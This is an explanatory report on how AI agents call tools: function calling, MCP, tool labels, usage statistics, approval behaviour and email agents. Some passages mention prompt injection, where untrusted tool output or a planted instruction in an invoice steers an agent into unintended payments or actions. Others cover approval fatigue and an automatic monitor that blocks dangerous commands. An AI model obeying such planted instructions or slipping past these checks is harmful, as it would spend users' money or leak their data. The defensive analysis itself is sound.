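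All five tools only returned information, and the method depended on this because Schick and colleagues executed every candidate call before they knew whether it was useful. With a payment tool, they would have made as many as 25 payments per document, and filtering the unhelpful calls out of the training data would not have reversed those payments. The filter would also have been a poor way to choose which payments to make, because a payment confirmation does little to help predict the next words of a web page. Training on whole tasks in a simulated environment avoids both problems, because no real money is spent and the reward depends on the outcome of the task.

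### Function calling as a product

OpenAI released function calling to developers on 13 June 2023. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) describes two models, versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, that the company had fine-tuned to recognise when a request needed a function and to write the function's arguments in JSON, a standard text format made up of named fields. Toolformer had been trained to use five particular tools, whereas function calling let a developer describe a new function in the prompt, which the model could then call without having been trained on it.

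The structured format also removed a common source of failure. Earlier harnesses had to find the action in the model's free text, which is why GPT-4o scored zero on ALFWorld in tests by Bhambri and colleagues. Anthropic's *How tool use works* now advises developers to use a tool call instead of writing code to extract a decision from a model's prose. In *OpenAI*, a June 2023 post about the announcement, the programmer Simon Willison described the feature as effectively an implementation of ReAct, with the developer's code running the function and passing back the result.

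Function calling included tools that take actions from the start. One example in OpenAI's announcement turned a request to ask a friend to coffee into a call to an email function, with an address and a body. The same announcement cited a demonstration in which untrusted data in a tool's output led a model to take unintended actions. OpenAI advised developers to take information only from trusted tools and to have users confirm any action with real-world impact, such as sending an email or making a purchase. Most current advice elaborates on these recommendations.

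Training has since moved closer to the way people use the tools. OpenAI's *o3/o4-mini Function Calling Guide* describes models trained to call tools in the middle of their reasoning, as in the loop MiniMax trains for. Anthropic goes further for a few common tools, including the shell (the command line), file editing, and control of a desktop or browser. It publishes fixed descriptions of these tools and has optimised Claude on thousands of successful runs that used those exact descriptions. According to Anthropic, Claude calls these tools more reliably than custom tools that do the same job, and recovers from errors better.

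### One payment, from description to result

In step 8 of the invoice run, the agent paid €1,840 to Harrow Lighting. Several things have to happen between the model's decision to pay and the transfer, and the developer can add a check to most of them.

The model first receives a description of the tool. In its current guide, *Function calling*, OpenAI asks developers for a name, an explanation of when and how to use the tool, and a schema, a formal list of the arguments and their types. A payment tool might take an account number, an amount, a currency from a fixed list and a reference. OpenAI puts these descriptions into the model's context, in a syntax its models have seen in training. They take up space there, and the developer pays for them as input. OpenAI suggests testing a description by asking whether an intern could use the function correctly from the same text.

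Having read the invoice and the purchase order, the model then writes a call. In a simplified form, with most of the account number left out, it would look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "pay_supplier",
  "arguments": {
    "account": "…3096",
    "amount": 1840.00,
    "currency": "EUR",
    "reference": "2208"
  }
}
```

Each call carries an identifier so that the harness can later match the result to the call. OpenAI's strict mode makes the arguments conform to the schema. Without it, the model tries to follow the schema but may not succeed, so OpenAI recommends leaving strict mode on. But strict mode checks only the form of the arguments, not whether they are correct. A payment call with an amount of €18,400 instead of €1,840, or with somebody else's account number, can still conform to the schema.

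Next, the harness reads the call and decides whether to run it, without relying on the model's reasoning. A minimal harness looks up the name and passes the arguments to the matching function. A more careful one could open order 771 itself, confirm that the total and account match the call, look for an earlier payment with the same reference, and require the user's approval if the amount is large.

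The harness adds the credentials only after this, and Weber places them outside the model. A model can't copy a bank password into an email if the password was never in its context. The account is still exposed, because the bank receives a correctly authenticated request and can't tell whether the model read the invoice properly or followed an instruction planted in it. The credential's permissions limit the damage. A credential that can only pay suppliers already on file is much safer to use with an agent than one with all the finance director's permissions.

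Who executes the call depends on the tool. For the payment, the customer's own software would contact the bank. According to Anthropic's documentation, the application runs the code for most tool calls. But Anthropic runs its web search, web page fetching and code execution tools on its own servers, and a single request can trigger several searches before the customer's application receives anything. The application usually receives information about what ran only afterward. A company that wants to add its own check before a call is executed therefore has to run the tool itself or rely on controls that the provider offers.

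Finally, the harness returns the result to the model, such as confirmation that the bank has accepted the payment. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* specifies a block containing the call's identifier, the content and an optional error flag. The block is sent in a message with the same role as the user's messages, but its type marks it as a tool result. The loop continues until the model stops calling tools.

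A model may also write several calls at once. This saves time when the calls are independent, such as opening the invoice and checking the calendar. But if the agent wrote the payment and its confirmation email together, the supplier could get a confirmation for a payment the bank had refused. OpenAI lets developers switch parallel calls off, which limits the model to one call at a time.

Choosing which arguments the model fills in is a safety decision. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model supply values their code already has, and gives the example of a refund function that gets the order number from the code. The payment tool could likewise take only the invoice number from the model, while the harness looked up the account and amount in the company's records. The model could still pay the wrong invoice, but it could no longer send payment for the right one to the wrong account.

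### How MCP connects agents to services

A company that connects its own agent to its bank can write the tool description itself. For thousands of services to work with many different agents, they need a common format. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024, lets services describe their tools to any compatible agent.

The service runs an MCP server, and the harness contains an MCP client. The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), describes the exchange. The client requests the server's list of tools, and the server returns a name, a description and an argument schema for each. The harness puts these into the context. When the model picks a tool, the client sends the tool's name and arguments to the server, which runs the tool and returns the result. The model never contacts the server directly, so the client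 can inspect every call and result.

A server can also request more input before finishing a call. A payment server might return a request to choose between two company accounts, and the client would then repeat the call with the answer attached. The list of tools can change after the server is installed, so a user who reviewed it at installation may not have seen all the tools the agent has now.

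The Model Context Protocol revision dated 28 July 2026 removed sessions, which clients had opened so that a server could link each call to the ones before it (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). Every request now includes the protocol version and the client's capabilities. In an example from the Model Context Protocol blog (2026), a search for "otters" used to need a session identifier that tied it to one copy of the server, but now any copy can answer it.

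If a task does need continuity, such as a shopping basket that fills up over several calls, the server returns an identifier for the basket, which the model must include in later calls. The Model Context Protocol specification warns servers with user accounts to treat this identifier as a name, not as proof of permission, and to check on every call that the caller may use it. Otherwise, anyone who obtained the identifier could use the basket. A server without accounts can check only that the caller has the identifier, so the identifier must be hard to guess and must expire.

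The Model Context Protocol specification also requires servers to validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise outputs. Most of its security measures for clients are only recommendations, including showing the user a tool's inputs before calling the server, asking for confirmation of sensitive operations, and keeping a log. Two agents connected to the same bank server may therefore treat the same payment differently.

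### Read-only and destructive labels

Since March 2025, an MCP server has been able to attach four labels to each tool. If the server leaves out a label, the client is supposed to assume the worse case.

| Label | What it describes | If missing | What a client might do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool changes nothing in its environment | Not read-only | Skip the confirmation |
| Destructive | Its changes may destroy something, as opposed to only adding | Destructive | Show a warning first |
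| Idempotent | Repeating the same call is safe | Not safe to repeat | Retry after a failure |
| Open-world | It deals with outside parties or content | Open-world | Inspect the output for untrusted content |

These labels are hints that nothing enforces, so a server can label a tool read-only and delete files with it. During the original review, the protocol's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers wondered how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. The protocol therefore requires clients to disregard the labels unless they trust the server, and lets each client decide which servers to trust. In March 2026, the protocol's maintainers wrote that most clients in practice trust a server because the user installed it (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Many servers have no labels, and clients vary in how strictly they apply the cautious defaults.

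Even an accurate label may convey less than a user would expect. The maintainers advise servers to mark a tool as not destructive if it only adds things. On a literal reading, that includes sending an email, which adds a message to an inbox, and making a bank transfer, which adds an entry to a ledger. Neither is easy to undo, yet a client that asked for confirmation only before destructive calls would run both without asking. The read-only label has a similar gap, because web reads can leak data. The open-world label covers part of that gap, but a client has to check both labels.

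A label on a single tool can't describe everything the tool might do in combination with others. A tool that searches a mailbox is more dangerous if the agent can also post to the web. Five proposals for new or related labels were open in March, including some for sensitive data and untrusted output. A working group with members from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others is considering whether the Model Context Protocol should also label results, or let labels vary between calls.

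The maintainers say that anyone who needs a guarantee should get it from network controls or a sandbox (a closed environment that limits what a program can reach). That seems right. The labels are useful for deciding when to interrupt a user and as input to a stricter policy, as long as the company running the agent knows who runs the server.

### Agents that work a screen

A lot of software has no tool description, but an agent can still use it as a person does, by looking at the screen and moving the mouse. The harness sends the model a screenshot, the model requests an action, and the harness carries it out and returns a new screenshot as the observation.

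The set of actions is small. OSWorld, a widely used test of computer use, has eleven, including clicking, dragging, scrolling, typing and pressing keys. Anthropic groups such actions into one toolset for desktops and another for browsers. A browser action might open a page, and its result can contain text and an image.

Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *OSWorld-MCP*, compared agents that could only use the screen with agents that also had narrower tools. They added 158 MCP tools for seven common applications to OSWorld and let agents choose between a tool and a screen action at every step. Installing an extension in a code editor, one of the tasks, took at least four steps on the screen, or one call with the right tool.

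With up to 15 steps per task, OpenAI's o3 succeeded on 8.3% of tasks using the screen alone and 20.4% with the tools. Claude 4 Sonnet, with up to 50 steps, went from 40.1% to 43.3%. Both models date from 2025 and are well behind today's. The step limit probably explains part of the difference between the two gains, because tools save steps, and that helps less when an agent has 50 of them. On tasks that called for four rounds of tool use, Claude 4 Sonnet never succeeded using the screen alone and succeeded 16.7% of the time with tools.

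Jia and colleagues also report that even the best agents had a tool invocation rate of only 36.3%, and conclude that the agents used the tools too little. However, this rate counts only completed tasks in which the agent used a tool where tools helped, or avoided tools where they did not. The rate can therefore never be higher than the agent's success rate, and an agent that always chose correctly whether to use a tool would still score low if clicking errors made it fail most tasks.

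The study also gives a reason to keep screen control despite the advantages of narrow tools. For 111 of the 361 tasks, none of the available tools made the work more efficient. Two of OSWorld's applications had no tools because of problems with software versions. One was Thunderbird, an email program, so an agent would have had to use screen control to send a message from it.

### Narrow tools and general-purpose ones

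A developer can list the few things an agent can do with a narrow tool by reading the tool's code, without knowing anything about the model. Suppose a payment tool can pay only twelve suppliers on file, with limits of €5,000 per payment and ten payments a day. However badly the model behaves, the company can't lose more than €50,000 a day through that tool, and the money can only go to those twelve suppliers. If the tool accepts only the number of an unpaid invoice and marks the invoice as paid afterwards, the worst the agent can do is pay a recorded invoice that the company should have disputed.

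An agent's possible actions can't be listed in the same way when it uses a browser logged in to the same bank. The agent can make a payment, add a payee, raise a limit, change the address for statements or apply for a loan. It can then open another tab and do something unrelated to banking. It can do whatever the sites within the browser's reach allow, using every login the browser holds, and this range grows whenever one of those sites adds a feature. A command line allows even more, because a single command can start any program on the machine or download a new one.

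The arguments also give the harness much less information. In the payment call, a simple rule can compare the "amount" field with a limit. A click has a screen position, which might be "Pay" on one page and "Cancel" on the next, so a check must include what the page showed at that moment. A shell command is easier to read, but it may run a script whose contents don't appear in the command. OpenAI's free-text tools have the same difficulty. They let a model pass any string, such as a whole Python program. A developer can restrict the string with a formal grammar, but a grammar that permits useful programs will also permit harmful ones.

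With general-purpose tools, developers mostly have to restrict the agent's environment instead of individual tool calls. They can run the agent on a separate machine, give it an account with few rights, and block network addresses it doesn't need. According to the MCP maintainers, developers of autonomous agents tend to regard confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes, while companies that use MCP want more labels than currently exist. A sandbox works well for a coding agent whose files have backups, but less well for email and payments, where the purpose of the task is to change something outside the sandbox.

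Narrow tools also have drawbacks. Someone has to write and maintain each one, and their descriptions fill up the context. OpenAI suggests starting a turn with fewer than 20 functions, and offers a search tool that loads the others when the model needs them. Jia and colleagues did something similar, because including all 158 descriptions at once would have made the context too long. For the invoice task, an operator could reasonably grant narrow tools for the mailbox, the orders and the payment, and leave out the browser, which would let the agent bypass their limits. The agent would then have to stop when a supplier accepts payment only through its own website.

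### Where calls go wrong

A model can choose the wrong tool. If it calls one that doesn't exist, the server rejects the call. Model Context Protocol classifies this as a protocol error, meaning a fault in the request itself. Clients may pass such errors to the model, although according to the specification the model is less likely to recover from them. Choosing an existing tool that does the wrong job is worse, because the call succeeds. For example, two connected servers might each have a tool named "search", one for public web pages and one for customer records. The specification recommends that clients add a prefix to tell the tools apart, but warns against using the server's own name as the prefix, because two servers can have the same name.

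Automatic checks more often catch wrong arguments. When a required field is missing or a date is in the past, the server returns an ordinary result marked as an error, with an explanation that the model can use. Anthropic reports that Claude will retry two or three times with corrections before it gives up and apologises. Retrying helps when the missing information is in the context. But Anthropic also notes that an invalid call usually means the model had too little information, and retrying can then lead the model to guess. A wrong guess does little harm if the argument is the city in a weather query, but if it is an account number, the harness would do better to stop and ask the user.

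An argument can also pass every automatic check on its form and still be wrong. If the agent takes the total from an earlier invoice in the same email thread, the call still has the right fields and types and a plausible amount, so the bank returns no error.

The model may also misread a tool's result. OpenAI lets the developer choose the result's format and leaves the model to interpret it, so "accepted" might mean that the bank has made the transfer or only queued it. An MCP server can reduce the ambiguity by declaring a schema for its results too, such as one with a status field that must be "pending", "completed" or "rejected". The client can then check the result against that schema before the model reads it.

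Timeouts are particularly awkward for payments. Suppose the bank makes the transfer but its reply never arrives, and the harness reports an error after 30 seconds. The model treats this as a failed payment and tries again, as it should after a failed weather query, so the supplier is paid twice and gets €3,680. The model can't tell by reasoning alone whether the first transfer went through, because that information isn't in its context. The harness can prevent the second payment by sending the same unique reference with both attempts, if the bank supports this, or by looking up the first payment before it allows another.

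## What agents do with their tools, in numbers

Two studies from early 2026 measured how agents use tools in practice. Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, counted the tools that developers had published and downloaded, and found that action tools made up 65% of downloads in February 2026. Anthropic, in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, classified almost a million tool calls made by its customers' agents, and found that only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. The two findings are compatible because the first is a share of downloads and the second is a share of calls.

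### What developers publish and download

Stein searched GitHub, where programmers publish code, and Smithery, a registry of MCP servers, for servers that had appeared since MCP's release, and found 73,338 candidates. Stein removed duplicates and servers that no GitHub user had starred, and had a language model discard entries that were only documentation or unrelated code. That left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools. The model then sorted the tools by purpose, using their public descriptions.

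To estimate which tools people wanted, Stein collected monthly download counts from NPM and PyPI, the standard sites for JavaScript and Python packages. Only 3,854 of the servers had this data. Their downloads rose from about 80,000 a month in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026.

Action tools accounted for 27% of downloads in November 2024 and 65% sixteen months later. Among servers from registered companies, such as PayPal and Google, the share rose from 21% to 71%. At first, the growth came mostly from tools for specific software, and later from tools that control a browser or a whole computer. The table compares what developers published with what people downloaded over the full period.

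| Kind of tool | Share of published tools (%) | Share of downloads (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Action | 36.0 | 64.8 |
| Perception | 50.6 | 31.7 |
| Reasoning | 13.4 | 3.3 |
| General-purpose (any of the above) | 14.3 | 45.4 |

General-purpose tools rose from 41% to 50% of downloads during the period, and 94% of general-purpose server downloads were for servers that could take actions. By contrast, 95% of downloaded perception tools were narrow. So the agents that could do the most often worked through a browser or a command line.

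Most of this activity was programming. Software and IT made up 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Business management, finance and customer service together made up 18% of the tools and 5% of downloads. Stein also estimated the stakes from a US government survey that asks workers how much their decisions affect other people or their employer's money and reputation. Most action tools supported occupations in the middle of that scale, such as systems administration. Finance was the exception. It had more action tools than expected for such high-stakes work, including a fast-growing number that can make payments.

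The survey rates whole occupations, though, and a tool may do only a minor part of the job. For example, the medical tools in the collection could process images but not authorise prescriptions. An occupation's stakes were also only weakly related to its number of action tools, explaining about 3% of the variation.

### Why a download is not a use

NPM and PyPI record installations, so a browser tool adds the same amount to the count whether an agent calls it ten thousand times or never. A coding agent that starts on a fresh virtual machine every morning may add to the count each day by downloading the same server again. But switching on a ready-made connector in Claude's app adds nothing, and neither does using a server hosted elsewhere. Stein warns that the figures may mostly reflect what developers try out rather than what companies run routinely.

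Stein also counts each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. If a mailbox server has eight tools for reading and two for sending, each installation adds eight perception uses and two action uses, even if the agent only sends. A browser server that lists clicking, typing and dragging as separate tools adds three action uses. The 65% therefore depends partly on how finely programmers divide a server's functions into tools.

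A few servers also account for a large share of downloads. On NPM, 13 servers received 79.3% of all downloads, and on PyPI, 13 servers received 42.9%. If the model misclassified a few of these, the totals would change noticeably. Stein's human labellers agreed with the model's labels only 72% of the time on which tools were general-purpose.

As a check, Stein looked at Smithery, which lists servers and records their use. Software and IT tools accounted for about 80% of uses there, compared with 90% of downloads, so the download data leans somewhat towards programmers. The growth in action tools is probably real, because a rise of 38 percentage points is hard to attribute entirely to flaws in the data, even if it owes much to a few popular browser-control packages. The exact figure of 65% is less certain.

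### Almost a million tool calls

Anthropic had better evidence of how agents are used, but from a narrower group. It randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which other companies' software uses to access Claude. Anthropic then used Claude to estimate from each call's context how risky the action was, how independently the agent was acting, whether a person was involved, and whether the action could be undone.

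Nearly half the tool calls were for software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. About 80% came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for approval. In 73% of calls, a person seemed to be involved in some way. Actions that appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer, made up 0.8% of calls.

"Involved in some way" is a loose category that includes much more than approval of the call in question. When Anthropic checked Claude's labels by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it labelled a call as having no person involved, but it sometimes labelled a person as involved when none was. This can happen when the context contains a user's message that the agent is only moderating. Anthropic therefore treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds. The figures could also be too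 low, because a customer might review an agent's work later in software that Anthropic cannot see.

People were less involved in harder work. Claude detected some human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds of them.

Anthropic also grouped similar calls and averaged their scores for risk and independence, each on a scale from 1 to 10. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for independence. Sending meeting reminders scored 1.7 for risk and 7.6 for independence. Trading cryptocurrency for profit scored 7.7 for independence but only 2.2 for risk, which is surprisingly low for irreversible transactions. Anthropic considers the scores useful for comparing actions but puts little weight on any single score.

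Some of these actions may not have happened. Anthropic could not tell whether the trades Claude ordered went through, and a developer's test harness can return "trade completed" without contacting an exchange. Anthropic also believes that many of the apparent data thefts were security tests. The riskiest groups of calls may therefore look more alarming than they were. But to protect privacy, Anthropic left out groups with too few calls or customers, so a dangerous use that only two or three companies had tried would not appear.

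### What 0.8% amounts to

About 8,000 calls in the sample, or 0.8%, were irreversible actions. At that rate, a service that handled 100 million calls daily would carry out 800,000 irreversible actions a day. Most would be harmless, such as ordinary emails to customers. But if one in a thousand were a serious mistake, there would be 800 a day.

A share this small is also sensitive to labelling errors. If Claude wrongly marked one reversible call in 200 as irreversible, those errors would account for nearly 5,000 of the 8,000. If it missed half of the irreversible calls, the true share would be about 1.6%. People also disagree about which actions are irreversible, as Waghmare and Sufi's review of their own register showed.

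Stein's 65% and Anthropic's 0.8% are compatible because the first describes what agents are equipped to do and the second describes how often they do something irreversible. Suppose a developer installs a server with 20 tools, 13 of which can change something. Stein's method would count 65% of that download as action. The developer's agent then makes 125 calls, of which 70 read files, 54 edit files or run tests, and one sends a message to a customer. More than two fifths of the calls are actions, but the developer can undo every edit from a saved copy, so only the message, 0.8% of the calls, is irreversible.

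The 0.8% doesn't apply to every agent. Anthropic sampled individual calls, so the average reflects coding agents, which make hundreds of small calls, far more than agents that send email or make payments in a few calls. The invoice run described earlier takes five calls, and two of them (40%), the payment and the email to the supplier, are hard or impossible to reverse. If a company ran that agent once alongside a coding agent that made 245 reversible calls, the company's overall share of such hard-to-reverse calls would be 0.8%.

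### Who uses agents now

Both studies end in the first weeks of 2026, and the number of users has grown much since then. The best public evidence comes from Codex, which OpenAI first released as a coding agent and now also offers for office work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that Codex's active users increased more than fivefold in the first half of the year. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that it had over 5 million weekly users by June, and that about a fifth of them were knowledge workers, a group growing more than three times as fast as developers.

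That is still a minority of the people who use AI. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* reported from the same research that about 17% of active users at outside organisations used Codex, up from almost none in August 2025. Among consumers, the share was under 1%. But because agents produce much more text than chatbots, Codex accounted for 16.5% of the text OpenAI's models generated for individual users and 63% of the text they generated for organisations.

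For the same reason, figures based on tokens (the units in which providers measure text) overstate how many customers run agents. On OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many different models, accounts linked to agents used 79% of tokens in November 2026, up from 19% in December 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter finds AI agents drive most token use on its platform* (2026).

People are also handing over larger pieces of work. Johnston and colleagues report that more than 10% of Codex users manage three or more agents at once at some point each week. Axios describes a sample in which about a quarter of individual users had made at least one request that a model estimated would take an experienced person over eight hours. The sample included only people who had allowed OpenAI to train on their data.

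We know less about how much agents do without anyone starting them. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Kharazian, 2026) uses data from the corporate-card company Ramp to examine when businesses use AI. If agents worked around the clock, Sunday would account for about a seventh of the week's tokens, or 14%. Its share fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% by the third quarter of 2026, almost the same as Sunday's share of card purchases. Kharazian concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours. The data is better evidence that employees start the work than that they supervise it, because an agent that someone launches on Tuesday morning counts as Tuesday's use whether or not anyone watches it.

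The newer data mainly changes the likely mix of actions. In July, Anthropic published a sample of 1.2 million sessions with Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. A third involved business processes, such as compiling reports and coordinating spreadsheets, and another 16.4% involved slides, documents and proposals, according to CFi.CN's *Anthropic推Claude Cowork AI 用户多用于业务辅助任务* (2026). Much of that work is as easy to undo as editing code. But an office agent works more closely with email and accounts than a coding agent does, so its share of irreversible calls could well be higher. Even if the share stayed at 0.8%, five times as many calls would mean five times as many irreversible actions.

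### Approving less and interrupting more

At the time of Anthropic's study, its coding agent, Claude Code, by default asked users to approve each action, but they could switch to full automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

Anthropic found that more experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. A turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops. Users with about 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and experienced users about 9%. Anthropic thinks people move from checking each step in advance to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

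That is plausible, but the data could have other explanations. The comparison covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more trusting from the start, and they may set harder tasks that need more correction. Interruptions also don't always mean that Claude was in difficulty. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, while in 17% of cases Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

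Claude also stopped on its own to ask questions, and on complex tasks it did this more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of these stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it requested confirmation before acting.

Interrupting an agent works well for code, which people can test and restore. It's a poor safeguard for an email or a payment, because the action is over by the time anyone reacts. A person has to approve these actions beforehand, and newer evidence suggests that people judge requests poorly when an agent asks them often.

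According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests. Careful users would approve nearly every request if nearly all were safe, so this rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they are evidently willing to refuse when they read something closely. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands.

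Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks without knowing what the study measured. Partway through, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They refused about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic also has an automatic check, in which a model reviews each call and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. It stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused six that the check had allowed, and the remaining 110 got past both.

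The testers had less reason to be careful than they would at work, because the test environment held none of their own files. Anthropic was also testing its own product. Even so, the difference is very large, and the decline over a session is what one would expect if people had stopped reading.

In August 2026, Anthropic made the automatic check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. If the check blocks three calls in a row or 20 in a session and Claude can't make progress, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. February's approval rates predate the new default. In sessions without approval requests, a model now usually checks calls in advance, whereas previously nothing did.

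People can't make up for this by reading more. By August 2026, agents' interactive hours at Anthropic outnumbered employees' hours six to one, according to Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*. Even non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents wrote.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of software developers, found that the freedom they gave agents depended much more on the developer than on the activity. Two colleagues doing the same job might therefore give an agent very different powers, and the study recommends that teams agree on permissions. It also suggests matching permissions to risk, as Waghmare and Sufi do. If one call in 125 is irreversible, as in Anthropic's figures, a harness that could reliably identify those calls would request approval once where it might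 now do so 125 times. For the invoice agent, it would still request approval for two calls in five.

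## Sending email and messages

The invoice agent described earlier finishes by sending the supplier a short email. As of late 2026, assistants from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic can all send email. They differ in when they ask the user first, and their settings are complicated enough that the same assistant may ask one person before sending but not another.

### What an email agent may be able to do

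A harness can grant separate permissions for the different things an agent can do with email. Anthropic's *Superhuman Mail*, a directory page for one mail app's connector, lists 19 tools. One writes a draft and another sends it, so a harness can allow the first and withhold the second.

| Power | What it allows | Whether anyone can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Read and search | Finding messages, opening attachments | Nothing in the mailbox changes, but the text is now in the agent's context |
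| Draft | Writing a message without sending it | Yes, by discarding the draft |
| Send or reply | Delivering new text to other people | Only during the few seconds for which some services hold a message back |
| Forward | Passing existing text to someone new | As for sending |
| Label, archive or move | Changing where a message appears | Yes, if the owner can find it |
| Delete | Moving a message to the bin, or erasing it | From the bin, for a limited time; after erasure, no |
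| Set rules | Having the mail service handle future messages automatically | The owner can remove the rule, but not recall what it has already forwarded |

Some services let users undo a send. The Superhuman connector has a tool for this, and Gmail can hold a message for up to 30 seconds before sending it. This helps a person who notices a typo right after pressing send, but it helps much less when an agent sends the message while its owner is in a meeting.

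Forwarding an email can disclose much more than replying to it. The model writes the text of a reply, and a reviewer can read all of it, but a forward may include a long thread that its writers never meant the new recipient to see. Copilot Cowork, Microsoft's agent for office work, can forward entire threads with their attachments, according to Microsoft's *Get started with Cowork*.

Mail rules are easy to underestimate because they keep working after the agent has stopped. A person who approves a forwarding rule consents to forwarding every future message that matches it, not just a single email. Microsoft's approval card for mail rules states exactly what the rule will do.

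Composio, which supplies ready-made tools for agents, has one that deletes Gmail drafts. In the tool's description, Composio says the deletion is permanent and instructs the model to get the user's explicit confirmation before calling the tool. Like any rule in the context, this instruction works only if the model follows it.

Mail providers also separate some of these powers. OpenAI's *Outlook Email and Calendar apps in ChatGPT* lists different Microsoft permissions for reading mail, changing it, sending it and altering mailbox settings, with further versions for shared mailboxes. The agent in Dema's *Gmail* can send findings to colleagues from a user's account but cannot read the inbox.

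### Why a mailbox is an unusual place to act

Anyone who knows an email address can put text in front of the agent that reads its mail. A mailbox fills up with untrusted content from strangers, whereas colleagues probably wrote most of what is on a company's shared drive. Incoming mail can also start an agent. OpenAI lets eligible users create a task that runs when a new message reaches their Gmail account, with conditions on the sender or subject. The sender then influences when the agent runs as well as what it reads. For the invoice agent, a condition that names Harrow Lighting's address would be much narrower than one that looks for "invoice" in the subject line. Anyone can write that word there, including the senders of the fraudulent invoices described in a later section.

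A mailbox may hold contracts, medical results, quarrels and password-reset links, unsorted by sensitivity, and an agent that needs one invoice will often get permission to search all of it. In enterprise workspaces, administrators can stop ChatGPT from retrieving Outlook messages that carry chosen sensitivity labels. This works only if somebody has labelled the message, and OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* notes that the setting does not inspect the labels inside attached files. Retrieved data can also remain after the task ends. Anthropic keeps data from its Google connectors with the chat that used it, so a user who wants to remove that copy has to delete the chat.

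When an agent sends email from an employee's account, the recipient will normally assume that the employee wrote the message, or at least read it. If the agent quotes the wrong price, the customer has a written offer in the employee's name. With the right permissions, ChatGPT can also send plain-text email from a shared mailbox, such as a finance department's, and a mistake in that email would appear to come from the whole department.

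Text messages raise the same problem, and the people exchanging them usually know each other better. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* release notes for August 2026 describe a plugin that lets the desktop app on recent Macs search a person's iMessage, SMS and RCS conversations and send messages in them.

### When the assistants ask first

All four companies' assistants can ask for approval before sending email. The table gives the usual behaviour, and the settings or circumstances in which an assistant may send a message without the user reviewing it first.

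| Assistant | Before it sends | When mail may go without a new approval |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, connected to Gmail or Outlook | Depends on the permission level; sending may need extra review | The user has chosen a looser level, or "Always allow" where ChatGPT offers it |
| Gemini Spark, Google's personal agent | Asks for confirmation | Google promises confirmation only for "certain actions", and warns about schedules that run unattended |
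| Copilot Cowork | Typically shows the message and waits | The user has chosen "Don't ask again" for similar actions in that conversation |
| Claude, connected to Gmail | Asks each time, outside Auto mode | Auto mode is on, or the user has permitted sending in advance |

Anthropic's entry applies only "outside Auto mode". Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* explains that in Auto mode Claude can send, reply to and forward emails without asking, unless an automated check flags the action as risky or the user's organisation requires approval. Anthropic announced in October that this kind of check would become the default in most of its Claude apps, so approval for every email may become the exception. Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions. A user who wants to see each message can switch to Manual or, where the option is available, set the sending tool to "Always ask".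 On Team and Enterprise plans, account owners decide whether members may let Claude take these actions without asking.

OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four permission levels. "Always ask" requires approval even for reading. "Allow read actions" requires approval for changes, "Allow low-risk actions" requires it only for some changes, and "Allow all actions" doesn't require it for any action the app supports. The standard account-wide menu omits the last level, but a particular app or connected account may offer it. OpenAI lists sending an email among the actions that may need additional review, so someone who has chosen "Allow low-risk actions" can't be certain from the label whether ChatGPT will send a given message without asking. ChatGPT may also refuse a sensitive action instead of requesting approval. "Always allow" is not available to members of managed workspaces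 or for actions that need extra safety review.

An approval is only useful if the person sees what they are approving. Microsoft's *Explore how Cowork works* describes a dialog that shows the full email above buttons marked Send and Cancel. In TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature*, the tester had to click "Details" to read the exact message before clicking "Allow". People who approve nearly every request, as Claude Code's users do, will probably not click "Details" every time.

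In Cowork, "Approve All" lets every pending action proceed at once, and "Don't ask again" approves similar actions for the rest of the conversation. If "similar" means any email, a user who chooses "Don't ask again" for a note about lunch also approves a later email to a customer. Microsoft lists these standing approvals in a side panel, where the user can review them.

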